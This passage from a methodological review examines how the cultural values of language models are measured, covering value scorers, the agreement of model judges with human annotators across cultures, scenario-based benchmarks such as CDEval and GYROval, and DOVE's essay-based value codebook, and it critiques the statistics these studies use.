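| Survey answer | 4 out of 5 ("disagree") on the duty to care for parents |
| Rubric | Family duty 3 out of 6, independence 5 out of 6 |
| Trained classifier | Self-direction +1, benevolence +1, tradition −1, all others 0 |
| Extraction and rating | Self-direction +0.82, benevolence +0.85, tradition −0.60 |

ValueLlama classified relevance correctly for 90.0 percent of 200 test items and direction for 91.5 percent. But these items came from questionnaires and were written to express a particular value clearly, which chatbot advice rarely does. On 791 human blogs, GPV's scores for four broad groups of values correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an established method that counts value-related words, so at least one of the two methods must be measuring something other than these values.

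GPV was right 85.6 percent of the time when predicting which of two language models was safer, compared with 56.7 percent for questionnaires. But Ye and colleagues had applied GPV to replies to prompts from the same safety benchmark, which gave it an advantage.

They also point out that ValueLlama learns during training which values tend to go together. Correlations between values in its scores may therefore come partly from ValueLlama itself. This is a problem for *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025), which used GPV to score 693 model subjects and built a new system of values from such correlations.

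### Mentioning a value and supporting it

The reply about the mother mentions a tradition in its first sentence and argues against following it in the second. Scorers that report only whether a value is present would count this reply towards tradition, while scorers that report whether the text supports or opposes the value would count it against. If a model mentioned family duty in every reply only to reject it, tradition would rank first among the model's values by presence and last by support.

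The two can also be confused during extraction. Suppose the first model wrongly treats the opening sentence as the author's own view and adds the statement "children should take in their aging parents", which scores +0.80 for tradition. The average then rises from −0.60 to +0.10, and the reply appears to support tradition slightly.

Values can rank differently by how often they are detected and by how much they are supported. In the free answers that Chetvergov and colleagues collected for *STONIC*, their main scorer detected self-direction more often than any other value, in 28 percent of answers. But self-direction ranked only fifth by support, because when it was mentioned, it was supported much less consistently than values such as benevolence.

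### Five scorers on the same answers

Chetvergov and colleagues also ran five scorers on the same free answers to check how much their results depended on the scorer. Their main scorer was GPV's extraction followed by ValueLlama. Three others used DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained to detect values in arguments that crowdworkers had labelled. The fifth was a version of FULCRA. The table compares each with DeBERTa reading the answers sentence by sentence.

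| Scorer | What it reports | Answers with any value | Correlation with reference | Same top value as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction and ValueLlama | Support | 53.1% | 0.311 | 31.3% |
| FULCRA | Support | 97.1% | 0.456 | 32.1% |
| Extraction and DeBERTa | Presence | 96.3% | 0.842 | 58.8% |
| DeBERTa, whole answer | Presence | 97.1% | 0.976 | 82.2% |
| DeBERTa, by sentence (reference) | Presence | 97.1% | – | – |

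The correlations measure similarity to the reference, not accuracy. The highest, 0.976, compares DeBERTa with itself, and even then the top value changed in 18 percent of answers. Some of the low agreement is justified, because when a text criticizes a value, a scorer that measures support for that value should give a different result from one that measures its presence.

That can't explain universalism's ninth place in *STONIC*'s free answers, since nearly all the universalism that ValueLlama detected was supportive. When DeBERTa rated the same extracted statements, universalism came first. ValueLlama seems to have missed many cases. The researchers looked at eight answers in which ValueLlama found nothing and DeBERTa found a strong value, and all eight contained an explicit value statement. ValueLlama often overlooked statements such as those about environmental responsibility. Universalism's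 low rank is therefore probably due more to ValueLlama's scoring than to the models' values.

Three annotators also labelled 200 of the free answers. For each of the ten values, they chose between absent, supported, opposed, and mentioned without a clear direction. On whether a value was present at all, pairs of annotators agreed 73.8 percent of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which the kappa statistic corrects for:

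κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement, so κ is (0.738 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.42. A κ of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. People agreed only moderately about which values a text contained, so no scorer can closely match all of them.

The researchers then tested how well three of the scorers separated the values that most annotators found present from those they found absent. They measured this by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FULCRA scored 0.893, extraction with DeBERTa 0.784, and extraction with ValueLlama 0.585. FULCRA's score covers only 91 of the 200 answers, so it isn't fully comparable with the other two.

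Chetvergov and colleagues decided against FULCRA as their main scorer because it finds several values in almost every answer, 3.5 on average, and scores the top two almost equally. But the agreement figures imply that the human annotators also marked three or four values per answer, about a third of the labels. FULCRA's labels may therefore be similar to those people would give, even if its scores don't show which value matters most.

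The weak result for ValueLlama matters because *STONIC*'s main comparisons between survey-style answers and free text depend on ValueLlama. But the test covered only whether a value is present in a text, while *STONIC* uses ValueLlama to judge whether the text supports or opposes the value. The study has no equivalent test of how well the scorers make that distinction, which matters most for a value profile.

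### Are the scorers culturally narrow?

Four graduate students with similar backgrounds reviewed the statements GPV extracted, and Ye and colleagues tested the method on models only in English. Readers from other cultures might interpret the same texts differently. For example, "hire a carer for weekdays" could seem kind to someone used to professional care, but a failure of benevolence to someone who expects children to care for their parents at home.

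Several 2026 studies compare language-model judges with annotators from particular cultures. They cover cultural fit, norms and taste rather than Schwartz values, so they are only indirect evidence about value scorers. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people from five African communities each rated about 40 AI-generated illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. They scored how well each story fitted their own community, from 0 to 100, and five models rated the stories on the same scale.

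| Community | Agreement among human raters | Correlation between judges and human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain why the judges did so badly on the AmaXhosa stories. Luo raters agreed with each other about as much as AmaXhosa raters did, yet the judges matched the Luo ratings well.

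For Xichangana, the main problem was that the judges scored the stories too high. They gave them between 60 and 69, while the human raters gave them 24.5 on average. One rater objected to a character who wore a hat to a medical appointment, which is disrespectful in that community, and another noticed that the Portuguese sounded Brazilian. For Kikuyu, two judges made the opposite error and scored the stories 14 to 16 points too low. Subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's scores would therefore make them more accurate for one community and less accurate for another.

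Model judges' errors don't always favor Western views. In *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), five American and five mainland Chinese annotators answered evaluative questions about 626 generated images of food, clothing and buildings. Americans may associate convenience-store food with low quality, for example, while people in China may see it as fresh and reliable. Ratings were fairly consistent within each group, but the correlation between the two groups was −0.12. On a five-point scale, the ratings of six model judges differed from the Chinese ratings by 1.03 points on average and from the American ones by 1.37.

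Much of this apparent Chinese lean came from leniency. The judges rarely gave a 1 or a 2, so when one group disliked an image and the other didn't, the judges' ratings ended up closer to those of the more generous group, which in this set was usually the Chinese group. Leniency wasn't the whole explanation, because for the Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese ratings even when the prompt told them to answer as an American. Whether a judge's developer was American or Chinese made a difference of only about 0.10 points.

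*JuICE* (2026), a test of whether judges can find cultural errors in long answers, cites earlier research in which judges often gave middling scores to texts in languages with little training data. A value scorer that did the same would make a model look more neutral in Igbo than in English even if the model expressed the same values in both. Researchers could then mistake this scoring error for an effect of language on the model's values.

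### Why agreement with one person isn't enough

Researchers often check a scorer by comparing it with one human coder, as Pourdavood did for 40 pieces of advice. High agreement shows that the scorer scores the texts as that person does, but not how many other people would score them that way. If the coder and the scorer share cultural assumptions, they will misread texts in the same way, and those misreadings will count as agreement.

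The choice of statistic can also make agreement look better than it is. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compared a Gemini judge with one human annotator on 1,238 answers. On each of the four criteria, their scores were within one point of each other for at least 87 percent of answers. But weighted κ, which penalizes larger disagreements more, was 0.83 on one criterion and only 0.10 to 0.26 on the other three. On one of those three, the judge ranked the answers much as the annotator did (ρ = 0.88), but its average score was about twice the annotator's. With only one annotator, there is no way to tell whether the judge was too generous or the annotator was unusually strict.

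Using a few more annotators helps only partly. In *The Culture Within* (2026), the majority label from three annotators matched each of two model judges on 90 percent of the 20 replies that all three annotators had labelled. With so few replies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. The task was also easier than finding values in open text, because the annotators and judges only had to decide whether a reply followed a documented norm.

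Using several models as judges doesn't solve the problem either. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found only moderate agreement (κ = 0.42) when Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules. Even models that agree can be wrong about other cultures. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*, Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) had three leading models match World Values Survey (WVS) questions to six "moral foundations", such as care, loyalty and authority. The models agreed well (κ = 0.70), and so did human annotators. The researchers then used these matches to score 15 countries and compared the scores with results from a questionnaire designed to measure the foundations. The two methods ranked the countries similarly on only three of the six foundations. The WVS may lack good questions about the other three, but the agreement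 among the judges did not reveal the problem.

A cross-cultural check therefore needs several annotators from each culture, who all label the same replies and mark support for a value separately from mention of it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also recommends human evaluation in every language studied and a record of how researchers chose the annotators. The sample must be large enough for each group, because with 40 texts, a correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0.10 to 0.63.

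Lee and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's agreement with each group of annotators separately. If American annotators give a reply 2 out of 5 and Chinese annotators give it 4, a judge that gives it 3 matches the combined average but agrees with neither group. Researchers should report two scores for the advice about the mother if people in two countries consistently read it differently.

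## Choice questions rebuilt as concrete situations

Some researchers avoid the scoring problem by keeping the choice format and changing the questions. Instead of asking how important obedience is, they describe a specific situation and offer two courses of action, both of which a reasonable person could defend. Each action fits one end, or pole, of a value dimension, and neither is correct. The score is

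score = choices at one pole / all valid choices

A model that picks the more hierarchical action in 24 of 100 situations therefore scores 0.24 for hierarchy.

### CDEval

*CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) established this approach with 2,953 questions that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers checked. The questions cover six Hofstede dimensions and seven topics, from family to science. One question is how you would handle a disagreement with a team leader. The options are to conform, because leaders have more experience, or to argue your case, because every member's view matters. Conforming counts towards high power distance.

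Seventeen models answered each question in three phrasings and with the options in both orders. GPT-4 chose the hierarchical option 24 percent of the time. It chose the option that avoids uncertainty in 27 percent of family questions but 59 percent of wellness questions.

Wang and colleagues gave more weight to the phrasings in which a model's answers changed least when the options swapped places. This makes each model's score steadier but makes models harder to compare. Qwen 14B's score comes almost entirely from questions asking for "A" or "B", and Baichuan 13B's from questions asking it to repeat the chosen option.

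They also compared models with countries by dividing Hofstede's national scores by 100. The United States scores 40 on power distance, so a model that picked the hierarchical option 40 percent of the time would count as a perfect match. But Hofstede's 40 comes from a different questionnaire and isn't a percentage of choices, so the distances between models and countries mean little. Still, the models came out closer to rich Western countries than to others, which fits the survey evidence.

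### GYROval

GYROval (Didenko and colleagues, September 2026) takes its format, topics and scoring from CDEval but replaces Hofstede's dimensions with a version of the cultural map's two axes. One runs from sacred to secular values and the other from obedient to emancipative values, which favor free choice and equality. Each axis has four facets, such as skepticism on the first and autonomy on the second.

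The 224 questions cover each combination of seven topics, four roles and eight facets once. In the four roles, the model advises someone, acts as an agent, chooses on a person's behalf or judges someone else's behavior. In an invented example, a teenager wants to study music instead of joining the family business. A model advising the parents would tell them what to do, while a model handling the applications as an agent would decide whether to send the one for music school.

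Twenty models took the test in English, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian models. Eleven also took it in Russian translation and repeated the English test at a higher sampling temperature, which makes replies more random. Two of the Russian models, YandexGPT and Alice AI, gave identical results on every usable question, so there were effectively 19 models.

### How Kendall's W works

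Didenko and colleagues wanted to know whether the models would stay in the same order when the role, topic, language or temperature changed. They used Kendall's W, which measures how well several rankings of the same things agree:

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings and n is the number of models. Each model's total is the sum of its ranks, and S is the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their average. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. The formula omits the correction for ties.

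The table shows four invented models in three roles, with each model's rank in brackets.

| Model | Adviser | Agent | Judge | Total of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 (1) | 0.70 (1) | 0.85 (2) | 4 |
| B | 0.70 (2) | 0.50 (3) | 0.90 (1) | 6 |
| C | 0.65 (3) | 0.55 (2) | 0.80 (3) | 8 |
| D | 0.50 (4) | 0.40 (4) | 0.75 (4) | 12 |

The average total is 7.5, so S = 3.5² + 1.5² + 0.5² + 4.5² = 35, and W = (12 × 35) / (9 × 60) = 0.78. The average score rises from 0.54 for agents to 0.83 for judges, but this does not affect W, which uses only the ranks.

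Random rankings give a W of 1/m on average, which is 0.50 for two rankings but only 0.14 for seven. A W of 0.51 could therefore be a sign of real agreement among seven rankings and of none between two. Converting W into the average rank correlation between pairs of rankings makes the results easier to compare:

average correlation = (m × W − 1) / (m − 1)

In the example, this gives 0.67.

### The ranking and the scores

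| What changed | Rankings | W by chance | W, emancipative | W, secular | Average correlation, emancipative | Average correlation, secular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 4 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Topic | 7 | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| Language | 2 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Temperature | 2 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All eight values of W exceed those from at least 95 percent of random rankings. The scores themselves varied with the model's role and the topic. Averaged over all models and both axes, the share of secular or emancipative choices was 0.573 when models acted as agents and 0.797 when they judged other people. It was 0.549 on science questions and 0.756 on family questions. Didenko and colleagues conclude that the ranking of models stays stable while absolute scores shift by more than 20 percent of the scale.

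The ranking clearly holds when the language or temperature changes. For changes of role and topic, the claim is too strong, since beating random rankings is a low bar and an average correlation of 0.35 is weak. Part of the weakness is unavoidable, because each role has only 28 questions per axis. The researchers estimate that even perfectly stable models would reach a correlation of only 0.56 on the secular axis and 0.80 on the emancipative axis when the role changed.

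The ranking is most stable across roles at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, and GPT-5 was always among the five least emancipative models. In the middle, T-Lite ranged from 4th to 19th place on the emancipative axis, depending on the role.

The shift between roles also has two possible causes, because each role has its own questions. The models may favor freedom more when judging other people, or the questions about judging may have more attractive emancipative options. Putting the same dilemmas to the models in all four roles would separate these explanations.

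Option order is a more serious problem. GYROval always shows the options in the same order, although CDEval used both orders. An automatic check identified the secular or emancipative option in 141 questions, and it was the second option in 129 of them. A model that always picked the second option would score about 0.91 on those 141 questions. A steady preference for one position would also shift a model's scores in the same direction in every role, topic and language, so it could produce some of the stability that W measures.

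Didenko and colleagues say that a pilot found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of the pilot's size or of which models it covered. They asked each question at least 30 times at temperature zero, where the typical model gave the same answer about 99.5 percent of the time, so they could have addressed this by reversing the order in half of those runs, without adding any more.

### Further than another model, but where among countries?

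If the order effects turn out to be small, GYROval can show that Claude Sonnet 4.5 makes more emancipative choices than GPT-5, but not whether either model is more emancipative than Swedes or Jordanians, because no people have answered the questions. A model's average also depends on the mix of questions, and adding more questions about judging other people would probably raise every score. Didenko and colleagues therefore don't place the models on the cultural map, where a country's position comes from standardized survey answers, not from a share of choices.

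Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, do put models on the map. They turned its ten questions into 600 two-option dilemmas. The question about the importance of religion, for example, became one about whether a company should replace religious holidays with elective ones. They converted the probability of each choice to the original survey scale. On the ten-point question about homosexuality, a 70 percent probability of choosing the accepting option becomes 1 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.3. But a model that takes the accepting side in 70 percent of dilemmas hasn't given the same answer as a person who chooses 7.3 on that scale. All three small models they tested looked more secular and more self-expressive in the dilemmas than in direct survey questions, so their positions on the map depended on the question format.

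Their study does include a check that GYROval lacks. Sixty-five Vietnamese people answered both the survey questions and matching dilemmas, and their answers were significantly related for six of the ten topics. For the other four, a person's survey answer may be a poor predictor of their choice in the dilemma. Similar checks in other countries would show whether the answers are related for the same six topics there.

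### Two languages and one set of authors

The Russian translation tests the effect of language because the questions are otherwise identical. It changed the models' scores by only about 0.03 on average, and no individual change was significant after correction for the number of tests. Didenko and colleagues had found in an earlier study with Hofstede's dimensions that changing the language often mattered more than changing the model, and "Clash of Languages" found larger effects of language than of model in free text. Didenko and colleagues attribute the smaller effect of language in their new study to the concrete situations. They may be right, but their earlier study also used different dimensions, questions and models.

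Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that two languages are too few for a claim about cultures in general. Gemini 2.5 Flash also wrote the questions in English, and translating them kept the same situations. Three experts screened the questions by criteria that the paper doesn't report. A dilemma that seems evenly balanced to these experts might have an obvious answer in Lagos or Hanoi, and dilemmas that are common there may be missing. The human index behind the emancipative axis has a similar weakness, since Sokolov found in 2018 that it lacks measurement invariance across cultural zones.

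Drawing on more countries can change what a test measures, so it doesn't always help. *The Culture Within* builds two-option scenarios from descriptions of social norms in 75 countries. One option follows the country's documented norm and the other contradicts it, so the test is closer to measuring whether a model knows the norm than which position it takes by default.

### Statements from real debates

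Researchers can also take their questions from existing debates. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, February 2026) collected 1,534 debates from the website Kialo, dropped those with fewer than three votes, and kept 281 statements relevant to at least one Hofstede dimension. A model lists arguments for and against a statement, then agrees or disagrees.

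Each statement has a label from −2 to 2 for what agreeing with it implies about a value dimension. Agreeing that "organ donation should be mandatory" counts as −2 on individualism, and disagreeing counts as +2. A model's score on a dimension is its average over all statements relevant to that dimension.

GPT-4.1, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 supplied the labels, and the same four models then took the test. If they share a mistaken idea of what a statement implies, that mistake affects both their answers and how those answers are interpreted. Four people checked a sample and accepted about 95 percent of the judgements that a statement was relevant, and their median scores were fairly close to the models'. But all four people came from the United States and Europe, so nobody from China checked the labels used to measure Chinese values.

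Negru and colleagues report that American and Chinese models reflect the values of the countries that developed them. Their main comparison exaggerates the gap because it leaves out the many statements on which the two groups of models gave the same answer. On the remaining statements, the groups get opposite scores if one agrees and the other disagrees. The table shows the results for all relevant statements, with the American models answering in English and the Chinese models in Chinese.

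| Dimension | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen 2.5 | Gap between the two countries' averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.08 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Masculinity | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 | 0.01 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
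| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.14 |

On every dimension, the two American models differed from each other by more than the American average differed from the Chinese average. These results, from only two models per country, are not enough to show that a model's values come from where it was made.

One advantage of statements from real debates is that no researcher wrote them to measure a particular value. But some are tied to one country's politics, such as a statement about Brexit and one about abolishing the American Electoral College, where support for abolition counts as a sign of low power distance. A model's answer to either may reflect what it has read about British or American politics more than its general attitude to authority or risk. The team also translated the statements with Google Translate, and no Chinese speaker checked the translations.

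### A human yardstick from seven countries

*ValueCompass* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people using a scenario survey. The survey was given to 112 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Germany, France and India. In its four scenarios, AI helps a novelist, a teacher, a doctor or a social worker who allocates housing aid. People rated how far the AI should align with each of 56 values from Schwartz's theory, rather than choosing between two actions. Five models rated the same values in the same scenarios.

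The researchers reduced each answer to "agree" or "disagree" and measured the match with F1, a score from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest average, at 0.529. All five models matched India worst, with scores between 0.235 and 0.345. People often endorsed national security, for example, while the models mostly rejected it.

These scores are hard to interpret because the researchers coded "disagree" as 1 and "agree" as 0. If they calculated F1 in the usual way, it measures how well the model finds the 1s and ignores values that both people and the model endorsed. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values and a model rejects 16, including 6 of those 10. They agree on 42 values, or 75 percent, but F1 is only 2 × 6 / (10 + 16) = 0.46. India's low scores could partly mean that Indian respondents rejected few values.

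The human sample is also very small, with four people per country in each scenario, and six of the seven countries are Western. Participants were asked what an AI assistant should value, and they called values such as wealth and enjoying life irrelevant to AI. Someone could care deeply about enjoying life and still not want a diagnostic system to consider it. The survey therefore measures what people want from AI, not the values of the seven countries.

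The approach could still be applied to GYROval's questions. Collecting a hundred answers per question in each of ten countries would mean 224,000 answers, or about 7,500 people answering 30 questions each. Such a survey would cost more than testing a model, but it would be smaller than many international surveys. Value Portrait has already collected human ratings of realistic replies, though not from separate national samples.

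### Why researchers keep the choice format

Letting models answer freely would again require a scorer. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asked three models for advice on ten dilemmas, including an arranged marriage and a conflict between a career and parents' wishes. The prompts covered ten countries and seven languages. Two language models scored the 840 replies on a scale from collectivist to individualist, but their scores correlated at only 0.575. One of these judges also gave such uniformly neutral scores for autonomy, authority and family that the study left them out. The main finding, that the advice was more individualist than local survey answers, therefore depends partly on which judges scored it.

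By contrast, testing a model on all 224 GYROval questions in both orders would take 448 short replies, and another team could repeat the test without agreeing on how to interpret the replies. Didenko and colleagues had five models reason before answering, which changed only 3 to 10 percent of choices. The choice format is therefore well suited to checking whether a new version of a model tends to choose differently from the previous one.

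It is less suited to predicting the answers users will read, because GPT-4 mostly presented both sides when Wang and colleagues removed the answer options from 60 of their questions.

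## Measuring values in essays and real conversations

Chatbot users usually ask a model to write something or help with a problem, and rarely to choose between two options. The model's replies still favor some values over others. Two designs measure values in this kind of text. DOVE compares a model's essays with texts that people in four countries published on the same topics. Anthropic labels the values in users' past conversations with Claude.

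### From essays to value codes

Lee, Yi and colleagues (2026) presented DOVE at the machine-learning conference ICML in *Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook*. They started with about 1.7 million texts from the United States, China, Japan and South Korea, including blog posts, student essays, petitions and answers on question-and-answer sites. A language model picked out the texts that expressed a personal view and wrote a neutral topic for each, such as what makes a good romantic partner.

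The team kept only topics with at least one text from every country. This left 15,213 documents on 824 topics: 7,277 from the United States, 4,951 from China, 1,662 from Japan and 1,323 from Korea. They test a model by having it write about each topic. The prompt normally assigns no nationality, so the essays show the model's default position.

Essays on the same topic can differ in style, length and subject matter without differing in values. DOVE therefore reduces each text to a set of value codes, short labels such as "filial devotion" or "personal autonomy". The researchers built these codes from 10,676 training documents rather than taking them from Schwartz or Hofstede. People wrote 9,110 of the documents, and three language models wrote the rest.

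GPT-5.2 first lists the values each author expresses, in statements such as "values appreciating small everyday wonders". Software then groups statements with similar meanings, and a language model gives each group a name, or code. The 1,309 codes include many near-duplicates, such as "filial respect", "filial piety" and "filial reverence".

The next step looks for a smaller codebook that loses little information. In slightly simplified form, it minimizes

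loss = reconstruction error − β₁ × H(codes within a document) + β₂ × H(codes across all documents)

GPT-4.1 nano tries to reconstruct a document from only the topic and the names of the document's codes. The reconstruction error is large if its version differs a lot in meaning from the original. A codebook with a single code called "goodness" would have a large error because it would give the model almost no information about the document.

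The entropy H is high when many codes get similar shares and low when a few dominate. The second term rewards a codebook that finds several values in a document instead of one. The third penalizes spreading the whole collection over many codes, which is what near-duplicates do. The weights are β₁ = 0.3 and β₂ = 0.08. (The main text of the paper describes the third term as encouraging the use of all codes, but minimizing entropy has the opposite effect, as the appendix correctly explains.)

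The procedure improves the codebook in rounds because no formula gives the best one directly. It merges rarely used codes with their nearest neighbors and splits some heavily used ones. For example, it merged "altruistic helping" and "selfless service" into "prosocial service", and split "curious openness" into "intellectual curiosity" and "intellectual openness". After four rounds, 213 codes remained.

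Four Korean annotators with training in psychology checked the result. They judged the codes adequate for 92 percent of 50 sampled documents. Of 100 sampled codes, they found 77 percent meaningful and 79 percent free of overlap with others. But the 50 documents were all in Korean or English, so this check didn't cover the Chinese and Japanese texts.

### Comparing two value profiles

A document's profile shows how its value statements are distributed over the codes. One American blogger wrote that people should believe whatever they like about death, because nobody knows the truth. DOVE gave this post 29 percent "personal freedom", 24 percent "embracing uncertainty" and 15 percent "time autonomy", with the rest spread over other codes. The profile of a country or a model is the average of the profiles of all its documents.

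The distance between two profiles is a relative of OpinionQA's Wasserstein distance, with the piles of sand standing on value codes instead of answer options. Moving weight between two codes costs

cost = difference in meaning × (1 − overlap in human documents)

so it is cheap to move weight between codes with similar meanings that often appear in the same texts. The distance is the lowest possible total of

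Σ (cost × share moved) + γ × (mismatch with the human profile) + γ × (mismatch with the model's profile)

The two mismatch terms make the transport "unbalanced", which means that a plan can leave some of the difference unmoved but incurs a penalty for doing so. This keeps a few strange documents from dominating the result. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ is 0.5. The full version also has a smoothing term and a correction for it.

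Suppose there are only three codes. Weight moves a distance of 0.1 between filial devotion and family harmony, 0.6 between family harmony and personal autonomy, and 0.7 between filial devotion and personal autonomy.

| | Filial devotion | Family harmony | Personal autonomy | Ordinary transport | Unbalanced distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human texts | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
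| Model X | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.74 |
| Model Y | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.210 | 0.062 | 0.38 |

Both models put 0.3 less weight on filial devotion than people do. Model X puts that weight on a closely related value and model Y on a distant one, so Y is seven times as far from people as X under ordinary transport, but only 2.4 times as far under unbalanced transport. In the unbalanced version, the optimal plan for X moves 0.22 to family harmony and adds a small penalty for the rest. For Y, it moves only 0.08, also to family harmony, because moving any weight to personal autonomy would add more to the distance than the penalty does.

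The last column converts distance to a score using DOVE's formula, score = (0.1 − distance) × 10. The real scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.68 for twelve open-weight models with 7 to 22 billion parameters, three from each of the four countries.

### Does DOVE measure culture?

Lee and colleagues compared DOVE with the World Values Survey (WVS), GlobalOpinionQA, CDEval, NormAd and NaVAB. NormAd has models judge whether behavior in a social situation is acceptable, and NaVAB measures their agreement with statements quoted from a nation's public figures and organizations.

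The first three columns show how alignment scores changed when gpt-oss-120b played someone from a given country. On a good test, scores should rise for that country, rise less for culturally similar ones and fall for dissimilar ones. The researchers treated China, Japan and Korea as similar to each other and the United States as different. The last three columns use the twelve models' scores without role-playing.

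| Test | Same country | Similar countries | Dissimilar countries | Correlation with other tests | Separation of cultures | Correlation with harmful-content detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WVS | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | −1.6% | −2.7% | −3.1% | −0.18 | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| CDEval | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | −0.14 | 0.02 | 0.24 |
| NormAd | 4.3% | 3.6% | −1.8% | −0.02 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
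| NaVAB | −1.2% | −2.1% | −0.6% | 0.04 | −0.88 | −0.21 |
| DOVE | 5.6% | 2.1% | −5.4% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.32 |

DOVE has the best pattern in the role-playing columns, but its average rise of 5.6 percent comes mostly from one country. Playing a Chinese person raised the score for China by 20.3 percent. Playing a Japanese person raised the score for Japan by 1.9 percent, and playing a Korean raised the score for Korea by 2.5 percent, less than playing a Chinese person did. Playing an American lowered the American score by 2.2 percent. The contrast between East Asia and the United States is better supported, since all six changes between dissimilar countries went in the expected direction.

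"Separation of cultures" is the average correlation between scores for similar countries minus the average for dissimilar ones. DOVE's separation is only 0.01, so it hardly distinguishes cultures. Across the twelve models, the published scores for China and the United States correlate at 0.84. Qwen3 14B scored highest for all four countries, while EXAONE, made by the Korean company LG, scored lowest for Korea. A model's score seems to depend much more on how closely its essays resemble human web texts than on which country those texts come from.

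DOVE's scores are at least repeatable. Its Cronbach's α, where 1 means perfect consistency, was 0.99 when the researchers repeated the test, 0.98 when they changed the prompt and 0.91 when they used different subsets of topics. The WVS reached only 0.64 on different subsets of questions. But DOVE's scores depend on which model reads the essays. When GPT-5 nano replaced GPT-5.2, Qwen3 14B's score for the United States fell from 0.59 to 0.12, so scores based on different models' readings aren't comparable.

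### What the correlation of 0.32 consists of

The paper's headline result is a "31.56% correlation with downstream tasks", which is an average correlation of about 0.32. The tasks all involve detecting offensive language. Lee and colleagues used one collection of comments in each country's main language, plus D3CODE, a set of English comments that people from all four countries rated. They checked whether models with higher alignment scores for a country also agreed better with that country's labels.

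Even a strong correlation would be indirect evidence, because spotting a slur depends on language skills and knowledge as well as values. A model that spots slurs reliably could still give advice that few people in the country would give.

The way the average combines the results is a bigger problem. Counting each of the five collections once and putting all the D3CODE results into a single correlation reproduces the 0.3156 from the published scores. That correlation has 48 points, one for each of twelve models in each of four countries. The same calculation reproduces the WVS figure. The D3CODE correlation is 0.59 for DOVE, largely because of differences between countries. All twelve models score highest for Korea on DOVE, and all but one also agree best with the Korean raters in D3CODE. This pattern doesn't show whether better-aligned models are better at detecting offensive language.

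Correlating the twelve models' scores separately for each country answers that question.

| Offensive-language test | DOVE | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese comments | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Japanese posts | 0.37 | −0.07 |
| Korean comments | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| English posts | −0.10 | 0.36 |
| D3CODE, Chinese raters | −0.55 | 0.60 |
| D3CODE, Japanese raters | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| D3CODE, Korean raters | 0.52 | −0.17 |
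| D3CODE, American raters | −0.20 | 0.61 |
| Average of the eight | 0.12 | 0.20 |

On this average, the survey does better than DOVE. If D3CODE counts only once, as the average of its four correlations, DOVE leads again, 0.20 to 0.14. Neither lead means much, because with twelve models a single correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant. The result can also depend on a single model. Without GLM-4 9B, which did extremely badly on the Chinese comments, DOVE's correlation on them drops from 0.39 to 0.02.

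The researchers used the same average to test which parts of DOVE matter. It fell from 0.32 to 0.22 without the term that reduces redundancy, to 0.13 with a simple similarity measure instead of optimal transport, to 0.09 with the unrefined codebook, and to 0.05 with no codebook. Each part appears to help, but the problem with D3CODE affects these figures too. The detailed scores for the version without redundancy reduction are also identical to those for the version without a codebook, which looks like a copying error, so readers can't use them to check the 0.22.

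### Who wrote the human texts

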